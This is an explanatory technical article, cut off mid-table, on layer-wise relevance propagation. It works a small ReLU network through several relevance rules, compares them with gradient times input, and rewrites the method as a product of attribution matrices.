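# Layer-wise relevance propagation as modified backpropagation: the matrix form of explanation methods built on the chain rule

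## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual outputs of a trained neural network. It takes the score that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "rooster" on one photograph, and divides it among the pixels. Pixels with positive numbers count as evidence for the class, and those with negative numbers as evidence against it. A group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin introduced the method in 2015 with university collaborators. The group's own short account, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, lists later versions for recurrent networks and for clustering.

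The division runs backwards through the network, layer by layer, from the output to the pixels. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network, runs in the same direction. The two procedures look alike and sometimes produce the same numbers, so it helps to work through both on one example.

### A small network and its derivatives

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every value from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output. Most of the literature on LRP assumes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With $x_b$ for the values entering a layer and $w_{ab}$ for the weight from input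 $b$ to unit $a$, the product

$$c_{ab} = w_{ab}\,x_b$$

is the contribution of input $b$ to unit $a$. The pre-activation $z_a$ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and no biases:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hidden units' values after the ReLU. For the inputs (1, 2) the pre-activations are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them alone and the output is 2·3 − 1 = 5.

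A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. An input usually affects a network's output through several routes. The chain rule gives the derivative as the sum over these routes of the product of the derivatives along each one. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its pre-activation is positive and 0 where it is negative. Both pre-activations are positive here, so the ReLUs don't change the products. For $x_1$, the route through the first hidden unit contributes 1·2 = 2 and the route through the second contributes 2·(−1) = −2, so the derivative is 0. For $x_2$, the routes contribute 1·2 = 2 and (−0.5)·(−1) = 0.5, so the derivative is 2.5. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, (0, 2.5).

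A large network has far too many routes to list, so backpropagation works backward one layer at a time. It first computes the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer, here (2, −1), then uses those to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer below, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The partial derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs form a matrix called the layer's Jacobian, and the chain rule multiplies these Jacobians together.

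The zero for $x_1$ is correct because a small change in $x_1$ leaves the output at 5. But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 4, because the second pre-activation becomes −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. The gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes around one input, so it can't be used to predict the effect of larger ones.

### What people want from an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as the problem of splitting a single prediction into one number per input feature. For an image, these numbers are usually shown as a heatmap. People can use them to check whether a model relies on something sensible. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs.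 Test accuracy alone would not expose this if the test photographs carried the same tag.

The gradient was an early candidate for such a map, and it takes little computation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, object that it explains the wrong quantity. In a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while the user probably wants to know what makes it a car in the first place. For example, in a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ for every image. The output splits naturally into the terms $w_i x_i$, which depend on the image and add up to $f$. Gradient×input extends this split to networks in general by multiplying each derivative by its input.

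An attribution from LRP or any of these other methods is generally not a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey point out that it becomes one only under assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey's survey cites work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The survey traces much of the disagreement to unstated choices in each method. In LRP, the main choice is the rule for passing a unit's score down.

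### Relevance and conservation

In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a set of constraints and left the exact formula open. Every unit has a relevance, its attribution score. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself, $f(x)$. Each unit sends messages to the units that feed it, one along each connection, and these messages must add up to the unit's relevance. The relevance of a unit lower down is the sum of the messages that arrive there from above. It follows that every layer has the same total:

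$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_a R_a = \sum_b R_b = \dots = \sum_i R_i ,$$

with the inputs on the far right. This is conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a junction also flows out, so that the total at one end matches the total at the other.

For a classifier, Samek and colleagues use the value before the softmax, the function that converts class scores into probabilities, as the starting score. A user who wants to know which parts of the picture support a different class can start from that class's score instead.

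Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. In the small network, the contributions to the output are 6 and −1, so the hidden units would get 5·6/7 ≈ 4.29 and 5·1/7 ≈ 0.71. These sum to 5, as required, but the second hidden unit gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

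Their preferred starting point keeps the signs. Each input's share is its contribution divided by the pre-activation:

$$R_b = \sum_a \frac{c_{ab}}{z_a}\,R_a .$$

Later papers call this rule LRP-0. On the small network it works as follows.

1. The output has relevance 5. Its contributions are 6 and −1, the shares are 6/5 and −1/5, and the hidden units receive 6 and −1.
2. The first hidden unit has relevance 6 and contributions 1 and 2, out of a pre-activation of 3. It sends 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$.
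3. The second hidden unit has relevance −1 and contributions 2 and −1, out of a pre-activation of 1. The shares are 2 and −1, so it sends −2 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$.
4. The inputs add up what they receive: 2 − 2 = 0 for $x_1$, and 4 + 1 = 5 for $x_2$.

The attribution is (0, 5). The sign flips in step 3, where $x_2$ receives positive relevance because it lowered the activation of a unit that lowered the output.

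Shares can be negative or greater than 1, as the −1 and the 2 show. They sum to exactly 1 only when the unit has no bias. A bias is part of $z_a$, so Bach and colleagues' formula assigns it a fraction bias/$z_a$ of the relevance, which no input receives.

### Why LRP-0 was not enough

One weakness, which Bach and colleagues noted themselves, is that a share grows without limit as the pre-activation in its denominator approaches zero. If the inputs are changed to (1, 3.98), the contributions to the second hidden unit are 2 and −1.99, so the pre-activation is 0.01 and the shares are 200 and −199. The harm is limited in this network because the unit's relevance has also shrunk, to −0.01. But the inputs still receive large opposite relevances, −2 and 1.99, from a unit that changed the output by only 0.01.

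The other weakness of LRP-0 is that its explanations are noisy. According to Samek and colleagues, they closely follow the gradient, which is erratic in deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever one linear piece meets the next. The number of pieces grows with depth until neighbouring inputs can have nearly unrelated gradients, an effect known as gradient shattering. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on using LRP to help compress networks, gives the same reason for switching to other rules.

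A function from Montavon and colleagues shows the jump. It computes the maximum of two positive inputs using three hidden ReLU units, whose pre-activations are $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half the sum of their activations. At most one of the two difference units is active, so together they contribute $|x_1 - x_2|$. Adding this to $x_1 + x_2$ gives twice the larger input, so the output is the larger input.

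For the maximum of two inputs, gradient×input assigns all the relevance to the first input at (2.01, 2), giving (2.01, 0), and all of it to the second at (2, 2.01), giving (0, 2.01). The output is 2.01 at both points, and each input changes by only 0.01. If relevance follows only positive contributions, the same points get roughly (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). A heatmap that reverses over such a small change is of little use to someone comparing two nearly identical photographs, though it is debatable whether an even split explains a maximum better, since only one input sets its value.

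Samek and colleagues note that each step of LRP can be read as a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and derivatives at a reference point. In this reading, LRP-0 uses the origin as its reference point. The origin is usually far from the actual data, and they think using it is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation.

### The other rules

The later rules all change only the share. The table lists, for each rule, the share of output $a$ that goes to input $b$. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) uses this form for LRP-β and LRP-γ. A superscript plus keeps the positive contributions and sets the others to zero, and a superscript minus keeps the negative ones instead. The last column gives the resulting attribution for the inputs (1, 2) of the small network.

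| Rule | Share of output $a$ for input $b$ | Attribution of $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{c_{ab}}{z_a}$ | (0, 5) |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{c_{ab}}{z_a + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_a)}$ | (0.12, 4.69) for ε = 0.1 |
| LRP-β | $(1+\beta)\dfrac{c_{ab}^{+}}{\sum_{b'} c_{ab'}^{+}} - \beta\,\dfrac{c_{ab}^{-}}{\sum_{b'} c_{ab'}^{-}}$ | (−6.67, 11.67) for β = 1 |
| z+ rule | $\dfrac{c_{ab}^{+}}{\sum_{b'} c_{ab'}^{+}}$ | (1.67, 3.33) |
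| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{c_{ab} + \gamma\, c_{ab}^{+}}{\sum_{b'} \left(c_{ab'} + \gamma\, c_{ab'}^{+}\right)}$ | (1.21, 3.79) for γ = 1 |

**LRP-ε** pushes the denominator away from zero, but this sacrifices some conservation. In the example, the attributions add up to 4.80, and ε absorbs the missing 0.20. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for such methods, considers this loss useful because it makes the result sparser and less noisy. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) is more critical, because the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary and has the most effect where the denominator is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule with ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network for the Lorenz-63 system, a standard small model of chaos. The scores resemble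 gradient×input, and the fairly large ε smooths them.

**LRP-β** treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by 1+β and β. Bach and colleagues wrote it with two factors α and β that sum to 1. Later papers reverse the sign of β, so that α − β = 1, and call the same rule LRP-αβ. With β = 1, the output of the small network passes 10 to the first hidden unit and −5 to the second, and the inputs receive −6.67 and 11.67. The total is still 5, but as the difference of two larger numbers. The first hidden unit has no negative contributions, which makes the second fraction in the formula 0/0, so the figures in the table use the convention of rescaling the positive shares to sum to 1.

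With β = 0, the negative part disappears and LRP-β becomes the **z+ rule**, also written LRP-α1β0. The output's only positive contribution is the 6 from the first hidden unit, so that unit receives all 5 and the second receives nothing. The first unit then splits its 5 in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives 1.67 and 3.33. If the starting score is positive, no relevance can be negative and no share can exceed 1, so the large cancelling messages from before cannot occur. But the rule also loses information, because the heatmap omits the effect of the second hidden unit, which lowered the output by 1.

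**LRP-γ** adds γ times the positive contributions before dividing. Samek and colleagues credit it to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019). At γ = 0 it is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. In the example, the relevance of $x_1$ is 0 at γ = 0, 1.21 at γ = 1, and 1.67 in the limit.

Advice on choosing among these rules comes mostly from experience with image classifiers. Montavon and colleagues report that β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A user can apply different rules in different layers, since each layer only needs the relevance from the layer above. Samek and colleagues explain their rooster example with LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers below, where they find it hard to separate the positive or negative effect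 of single pixels. They suggest reserving LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers. Conservation is not enough to choose between the rules, because LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule all return a total of 5 here but assign different relevance to $x_1$.

### Where the two backward passes meet

Multiplying the gradient of the small network, (0, 2.5), elementwise by the inputs, (1, 2), gives (0, 5), which is the LRP-0 attribution. The two methods also match one layer higher, where multiplying the derivatives at the hidden units, (2, −1), by the units' values, (3, 1), gives 6 and −1, the relevances from step 1. Sarpong and Commey list this agreement as a known result for ReLU networks without biases, so it does not depend on the numbers chosen here.

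Under the z+ rule, the backward pass no longer computes the network's gradient. Dividing the hidden-layer relevances, (5, 0), by the units' values gives (1.67, 0), whereas backpropagation gave (2, −1). Dividing the input attributions by the inputs gives 1.67 for both, whereas the true derivatives are 0 and 2.5. As with the gradient, the values from this pass can still be multiplied by the inputs at the end to get attributions.

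Layer-wise relevance propagation and backpropagation start at the same output and use the same connections and weights. Unlike backpropagation, LRP-0 divides by a pre-activation at every step, but it still gives the gradient times the input. The z+ rule also divides at every step and gives a different result. Why does the division change the result under the z+ rule but not under LRP-0?

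## How is relevance propagation written as a product of matrices?

Binder and colleagues write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, as in the chain rule, but with attribution shares in place of the Jacobians' partial derivatives. This common notation makes the two backward passes easier to compare.

### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

Let $g^{(r)}$ be the linear part of layer $r$, which turns the values entering the layer into pre-activations, and let $\sigma^{(r)}$ be the activation function that follows it. A network with $n$ layers is then the chain

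$$f = g^{(n)}\circ\sigma^{(n-1)}\circ g^{(n-1)}\circ\dots\circ\sigma^{(1)}\circ g^{(1)},$$

which reads from right to left, so $g^{(1)}$ acts on the input first. Binder and colleagues give each Jacobian one row per input and one column per output. The entry in row $b$ and column $a$ is the derivative of output $a$ with respect to input $b$, and for a linear layer that is simply the weight $w_{ab}$. The small network with inputs (1, 2) and output 5 has the Jacobians

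$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $J_1$ contains the weights of one hidden unit. The ReLUs have a Jacobian too, a diagonal matrix with 1 for every active unit and 0 for every inactive one. Both hidden units are active at (1, 2), so this matrix is the identity and drops out. The gradient is

$$J_1J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

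and each entry is the same sum over routes as before. Many textbooks put the outputs in the rows instead, which reverses the order of the product. Binder and colleagues keep the inputs in the rows but transpose every matrix and start from the output side, so their formula returns the same numbers as a row.

### Shares in place of derivatives

The network can also be drawn as a graph, with an edge from every value to every unit it feeds. Backpropagation labels the edge from input $b$ to output $a$ with the derivative $\partial g_a/\partial x_b$. For LRP, Binder and colleagues instead label it with the share of output $a$ that the chosen rule gives to input $b$, which is $c_{ab}/z_a$ for LRP-0. They write this share as $Att(g_a, x_b)$, except that they use $z$ rather than $x$ for the values entering a layer.

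The attribution matrix $M(g)$ collects these shares for one layer. For a layer with $S$ inputs and $R$ outputs it is

$$M(g)=\begin{pmatrix}Att(g_1,x_1)&\cdots&Att(g_R,x_1)\\\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\Att(g_1,x_S)&\cdots&Att(g_R,x_S)\end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same shape as the Jacobian.

For the small network, the columns contain the LRP-0 shares worked out earlier, with one column for each hidden unit in $M_1$ and one for the output in $M_2$. The two matrices and their product are

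$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&2\\2/3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}6/5\\-1/5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by the output, 5, returns the LRP-0 attribution (0, 5).

The attribution matrices differ from the Jacobians in two practical ways. First, $J_1$ contains only weights and stays the same for every input, whereas the shares in $M_1$ depend on the input, so a program has to compute them again for every image. At (1, 3.98), for example, the second column of $M_1$ is (200, −199). Second, the product of attribution matrices is already an attribution because each share contains the input value, while the Jacobian product still has to be multiplied by the inputs. The "$(x)$" at the end of the paper's formula marks the input at which the matrices are evaluated, not a multiplication by $x$.

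### Why the shares multiply

Relevance travels from the output to the input along many routes. On each route, every unit passes on a share of what it received, so the relevance that reaches the input is the starting relevance multiplied by every share along the route. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) starts from single routes and recovers standard LRP by summing their relevance. The paper is mainly about graph neural networks, which take graphs such as molecules as input, but the derivation also covers ordinary networks.

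The small network has four routes.

- From the output through hidden unit 1 to $x_1$: 6/5 · 1/3 = 0.4
- From the output through hidden unit 2 to $x_1$: −1/5 · 2 = −0.4
- From the output through hidden unit 1 to $x_2$: 6/5 · 2/3 = 0.8
- From the output through hidden unit 2 to $x_2$: −1/5 · (−1) = 0.2

The routes to $x_1$ add up to 0 and those to $x_2$ add up to 1. The two routes to $x_1$ cancel because they have equal size and opposite signs, but the final attribution doesn't show this.

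With more layers, the sum for input $i$ runs over one unit in every hidden layer:

$$A_i=\sum_{a_1}\sum_{a_2}\cdots\sum_{a_n}(M_1)_{i a_1}(M_2)_{a_1 a_2}\cdots(M_n)_{a_{n-1}a_n}\,q_{a_n}.$$

Here $M_r$ is short for $M(g^{(r)})$, and $q$ contains the values with which the backward pass starts. The last two factors are the only ones that contain $a_n$. By the distributive law, the sum over $a_n$ can therefore move inside the others, where it becomes the product of the matrix $M_n$ and the vector $q$. The same step works for $a_{n-1}$, and so on down to the input. What remains is the product formula:

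$$A=M_1\,M_2\cdots M_n\,q .$$

Multiplying by the matrices takes far less computation than following each route separately. Ten hidden layers of 100 units each give $100^{10}=10^{20}$ routes from one input to one output, but multiplying a vector by one of the 100×100 matrices takes only 10,000 multiplications. Working from right to left takes less computation because every intermediate result is a vector, whereas starting from the left requires multiplying whole matrices together.

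The intermediate vectors are useful in themselves because they are the attributions of the hidden layers. In the small network, $M_2q$ is (6/5, −1/5), and multiplying it by 5 gives the hidden units' relevances, 6 and −1.

The formula depends on two assumptions, for which Binder and colleagues cite the 2019 overview by Montavon and others. The first is that relevance passes through activation functions unchanged, even smooth ones such as the GELU, so the formula has no matrices for them. The second is that each batch normalisation layer, which rescales values inside the network, has been folded into the linear or convolutional layer after it, so these layers need no matrices either. This folding leaves the network's output at inference the same.

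### What the starting vector changes

The vector $q$ has one weight for each output of the network, and Binder and colleagues require these weights to sum to 1. To explain a single class, a user sets its weight to 1 and all others to 0. The result then gives each input's share of the output. In the small network, $x_2$ accounts for all of the output and $x_1$ for none.

The older convention starts from the class score itself. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), a critical analysis of LRP and related methods, sets the relevance of the final layer to the logit, the score before the softmax. For one class, the two conventions differ only by a factor equal to that score. The factor disappears when software rescales a heatmap for display, but it matters when someone compares the relevance in two images or when the score is negative. If the score is −5, an input with a share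 of 1 has a relevance of −5, so positive shares would appear as evidence against the class.

With several classes the conventions can produce different heatmaps. Suppose the small network has another output, $f_2=h_1-2h_2$, which equals 1 at the inputs (1, 2). Its contributions are 3 and −2, so the matrix of the last layer becomes

$$M_2=\begin{pmatrix}6/5&3\\-1/5&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_1M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

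With equal weights, $q=(1/2, 1/2)$, the formula gives (−1.5, 2.5). Binder and colleagues describe this result as LRP applied to the weighted sum of the outputs, here (5 + 1)/2 = 3. But if that sum were an extra linear unit at the top of the network, LRP-0 would divide its relevance in proportion to the contributions 2.5 and 0.5, giving (−1.5, 4.5), or (−0.5, 1.5) as shares of 3. The formula gives these shares when $q=(5/6, 1/6)$, so it can express both versions, but explaining the weighted sum itself requires including the scores in $q$.

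The requirement also excludes a contrast between two classes, such as the score for "rooster" minus the score for "hen", because the weights 1 and −1 sum to 0. The product can still be computed, but its entries no longer sum to 1. Binder and colleagues also require that no weight is negative for the bounds they derive from the formula.

### Conservation as column sums

Each column of $M$ lists how one unit divides its relevance among its inputs. If the column sums to 1, the unit passes on exactly what it received. Binder and colleagues use this as their definition and call a method relevance conserving if every column of every attribution matrix sums to 1. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones of the appropriate length, the condition is

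$$\mathbf{1}^\top M=\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Conservation for the whole network follows in one line. Multiplying the product formula by $\mathbf{1}^\top$ from the left adds up all the input attributions, and the condition then removes the matrices one at a time:

$$\mathbf{1}^\top M_1M_2\cdots M_n\,q=\mathbf{1}^\top M_2\cdots M_n\,q=\dots=\mathbf{1}^\top q=1 .$$

In the example, both columns of $M_1$ sum to 1 (1/3 + 2/3 and 2 − 1), as does the single column of the original $M_2$ (6/5 − 1/5). The columns of the Jacobian $J_1$ sum to 2 and 1.5, and these sums have no comparable meaning.

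LRP-ε does not meet the condition. With ε = 0.1, the columns of $M_1$ sum to 3/3.1 ≈ 0.97 and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, and the column of $M_2$ sums to 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98. Binder and colleagues mention that normalising the attributions can restore the property, but for LRP-ε without biases, dividing each column by its sum cancels the ε and leaves LRP-0.

A bias also changes the column sum. Sixt and colleagues avoid this in their notation by treating the bias as an extra input with the constant value 1. This adds a row to the matrix, so the columns sum to 1 again, but the relevance assigned to the bias is still not passed on to any pixel.

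In probability theory, a stochastic matrix also has columns that sum to 1. Each column can list the probabilities of moving from one state to each state, so no entry is negative. The matrix is square because the states are the same before and after the move. An attribution matrix usually has neither property. $M_1$ contains −1 and 2, which cannot be probabilities, and the original $M_2$ has two rows and one column. Binder and colleagues therefore call $M$ a generalisation of a stochastic matrix to negative values and non-square shapes.

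The comparison works better for the z+ rule, whose shares are never negative. Xiong and colleagues imagine a particle that starts in the last layer and moves one layer towards the input at each step. Its choice of the next unit depends only on where it is now, which makes its path a Markov chain. Under the z+ rule the matrices of the small network are

$$M_1^{+}=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1\\2/3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2^{+}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

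The particle always moves from the output to hidden unit 1 and then to $x_1$ with probability 1/3 or to $x_2$ with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities by 5 gives the z+ attributions, 1.67 and 3.33.

For rules with negative shares, the particle is only an analogy. Xiong and colleagues point out that the algebra remains valid, since the distributive law also holds for negative numbers. But some theorems about probabilities no longer apply. For example, a stochastic matrix cannot increase the sum of the absolute values in a vector, but $M_1$ turns (0, 1) into (2, −1), raising that sum from 1 to 3. The rule therefore affects how large attributions can become and whether the later layers still influence them after many multiplications.

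### Where LRP-β breaks the column sum

Binder and colleagues count LRP-β among the relevance-conserving rules. They argue that a unit's positive fractions sum to 1 and so do its negative fractions, so the column sum is (1 + β) − β = 1. This is true only if the unit has contributions of both signs.

Hidden unit 1 of the small network has no negative contributions, so its negative fraction is 0/0. If a program replaces this with 0, the column for β = 1 is 2·(1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, 4/3), and its sum is 2. In general the sum is 1 + β. Hidden unit 2 and the output have contributions of both signs, so their columns are fine:

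$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&2\\4/3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1M_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2/3\\11/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shares now sum to 3. For an output of 5, the attribution is (−3.33, 18.33), with a total of 15. Rescaling the faulty column to (1/3, 2/3) restores the earlier result, (−6.67, 11.67). The choice of convention affects the relative sizes of the attributions as well as their total. In absolute terms, the relevance of $x_2$ is 5.5 times that of $x_1$ without rescaling and 1.75 times with it.

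Conversely, if a unit has only negative contributions, its column sums to −β. This doesn't affect the hidden layers of a ReLU network without biases, because such a unit is inactive and receives no relevance from the layer above. The problem can still occur if a positive bias makes the unit active, or in the output layer, where units usually have no ReLU.

In a wide layer with weights of both signs, units with contributions of only one sign are probably rare. But average pooling after a ReLU has no negative contributions, because it takes the mean of a patch of values, so its weights are all positive, and its inputs are never negative. Applying LRP-β to such a layer would give every active unit a column sum of 1 + β. Software can avoid this by using another rule for pooling.

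The gap was still there when Binder and colleagues presented the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The proof for LRP-β in that version's supplement again assumes that the negative fractions and the positive fractions each sum to 1 for every unit. The upper limits on attribution that they prove for LRP-β still seem to hold, because if 0/0 counts as 0, each sum is either 0 or 1, and the inequalities only need it to be no greater than 1. However, the claim that the columns always sum to 1 fails.

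LRP-γ avoids this gap. It uses a single fraction whose numerators add up to its denominator, so each column sums to 1 whenever the denominator is not zero. If a unit has no positive contributions, the γ terms vanish and LRP-γ equals LRP-0 for any γ. The z+ rule gives 0/0 for such a unit, so LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule as γ grows only if the unit has at least one positive contribution.

### The same matrix under other names

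The attribution matrix appeared before 2025 in work by Sixt and colleagues, who call it $Z_l$ and write one step of LRP as $r_l=Z_l\,r_{l+1}$, where $r_l$ is the vector of relevances at layer $l$. With LRP-0, the entries of $Z_l$ are the same shares $c_{ab}/z_a$, again with inputs in the rows and outputs in the columns. They put the positive and negative fractions into separate matrices, $Z_l^+$ and $Z_l^-$, so that LRP-αβ becomes $\alpha Z_l^+-\beta Z_l^-$. This notation suits their study of long products of matrices without negative entries.

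Xiong and colleagues write the propagation matrices as $\mathbf{T}^l$. Their formula for LRP in an ordinary network multiplies the relevance of the last layer by the product of all the $\mathbf{T}^l$, and it holds for any rule. In a graph neural network, each matrix splits into blocks, one for each pair of nodes, and each column must sum to 1 over all nodes and units together.

| | Binder and colleagues | Sixt and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
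|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix of one layer | $M(g^{(r)})$ | $Z_l$ | $\mathbf{T}^l$ |
| Name of the matrix | modified gradient attribution matrix | derivation matrix | propagation matrix |
| Matrix nearest the input | $M(g^{(1)})$ | $Z_0$ | $\mathbf{T}^0$ |
| Start of the backward pass | $q$, with weights that sum to 1 | $f_k(x)$, the logit of class $k$ | $\mathbf{r}^L$, the relevance of the last layer |
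| Backward pass | $q^\top M^\top(g^{(n)})\cdots M^\top(g^{(1)})$ | $r_l=Z_l\,r_{l+1}$, layer by layer | $\mathbf{r}^0=\left(\prod_l\mathbf{T}^l\right)\mathbf{r}^L$ |
| Meaning of the letter $M$ | the attribution matrix | the 0/1 matrix of the ReLU derivatives | a mask that selects nodes of a graph |

Xiong and colleagues do not require normalised matrices for their algorithms, but their theoretical analysis covers only matrices whose columns sum to 1. They say that other matrices only scale the result by a constant for each layer, which has no practical importance. This is true if all columns of a layer's matrix have the same sum, but not in the LRP-β example, where the columns of $M_1$ sum to 2 and 1 and the proportions between the inputs change.

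This also applies to convolutional networks, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix whose entries are mostly zero. The first layer of VGG-16, an image classifier that Sixt and colleagues use in their experiments, takes 224×224 pixels in three colours and computes 64 values at every pixel position. Its attribution matrix has 150,528 rows and about 3.2 million columns, or about 480 billion entries. At most 27 entries in each column are nonzero, since each unit takes its input from a patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours. Storing the full matrix would be wasteful, and the backward pass only requires its product with a vector.

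## How does the product become backpropagation with changed derivatives?

Computing each share in an attribution matrix involves multiplying by an input value and dividing by a pre-activation. When two neighbouring matrices are multiplied, most of these operations cancel, because the lower matrix divides by a unit's pre-activation and the upper matrix multiplies by the same unit's activation. This leaves a chain of derivative-like numbers and a single multiplication by the input, which is why LRP-0 agrees with gradient×input and why software can compute LRP with ordinary backpropagation.

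### How the inner values cancel

Take one layer with inputs $x_b$, pre-activations $z_a$ and activations $h_a=\sigma(z_a)$. The LRP-0 share of unit $a$ for input $b$ splits into three factors:

$$\frac{w_{ab}x_b}{z_a}=x_b\cdot\left(w_{ab}\,\frac{h_a}{z_a}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{h_a}.$$

The factor in brackets is the modified derivative. Backpropagation has $w_{ab}\,\sigma'(z_a)$ in the same place, so the only change is that the ratio $\sigma(z_a)/z_a$ replaces the slope of the activation function.

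Let $D$ be the matrix of these modified derivatives, with inputs in the rows as before, and let $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ be the square matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$M=\mathrm{diag}(x)\;D\;\mathrm{diag}(h)^{-1}.$$

The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, so for a network with two layers

$$M_1M_2=\mathrm{diag}(x)\,D_1\,\mathrm{diag}(h)^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(h)\,D_2\,\mathrm{diag}(f)^{-1}=\mathrm{diag}(x)\,D_1D_2\,\mathrm{diag}(f)^{-1},$$

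where $f$ contains the network's outputs. The same thing happens at every hidden layer of a deeper network. If the backward pass starts from the score $f_k$ of one class, the last division turns this score into 1. The starting vector is then $e_k$, which has a 1 for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere, exactly as in backpropagation. The relevance of the inputs is

$$R=x\odot\left(D_1D_2\cdots D_n\,e_k\right),$$

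where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

In the small network at (1, 2), the hidden units have pre-activations and activations of 3 and 1. Both ratios are 1, so the modified derivatives are the ordinary ones and

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}J_1\begin{pmatrix}1/3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}J_2\cdot\frac15 .$$

The 3 and the 1/3 cancel, so the product is the gradient (0, 2.5) times the inputs (1, 2), divided by 5. This gives the shares (0, 1) from before.

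Division changes the result under the z+ rule but not under LRP-0. LRP-0 divides by the pre-activation, which for an active ReLU unit equals the activation in the next matrix, so the two cancel. The z+ rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions, which is larger than the activation if the unit also has negative contributions and no bias. The second hidden unit has an activation of 1 but positive contributions that sum to 2, so a factor of 1/2 remains. The output leaves a factor of 5/6. The z+ rule also sets the negative weights to zero, so the result would differ from the gradient even without these factors.

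### Modified derivatives for the other rules

The same factorisation works for any rule whose shares contain the input as a factor. For LRP-γ, Samek and colleagues write the relevance of an input as its value times a sum over the units above. For a ReLU layer without biases, the modified derivative in that sum is

$$D_{ba}=\left(w_{ab}+\gamma w_{ab}^{+}\right)\frac{\max(0,z_a)}{\sum_{b'}x_{b'}\left(w_{ab'}+\gamma w_{ab'}^{+}\right)} .$$

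This version boosts positive weights, whereas the formula that Binder and colleagues use boosts positive contributions. The two agree when no input is negative, which is always true after a ReLU. When an input is negative, a positive contribution comes from a negative weight, so $w^-$ has to replace $w^+$.

The table gives the modified derivatives for layers with non-negative inputs and no biases, where $z_a^+$ and $z_a^-$ are the sums of a unit's positive and negative contributions. The last column gives the product $D_1D_2$ for the small network at (1, 2). Multiplying this product by the inputs gives the earlier attributions.

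| Rule | Modified derivative $D_{ba}$ | Product for $(x_1,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $w_{ab}\,\dfrac{h_a}{z_a}$ | (0, 2.5) |
| LRP-ε | $w_{ab}\,\dfrac{h_a}{z_a+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_a)}$ | (0.12, 2.34) for ε = 0.1 |
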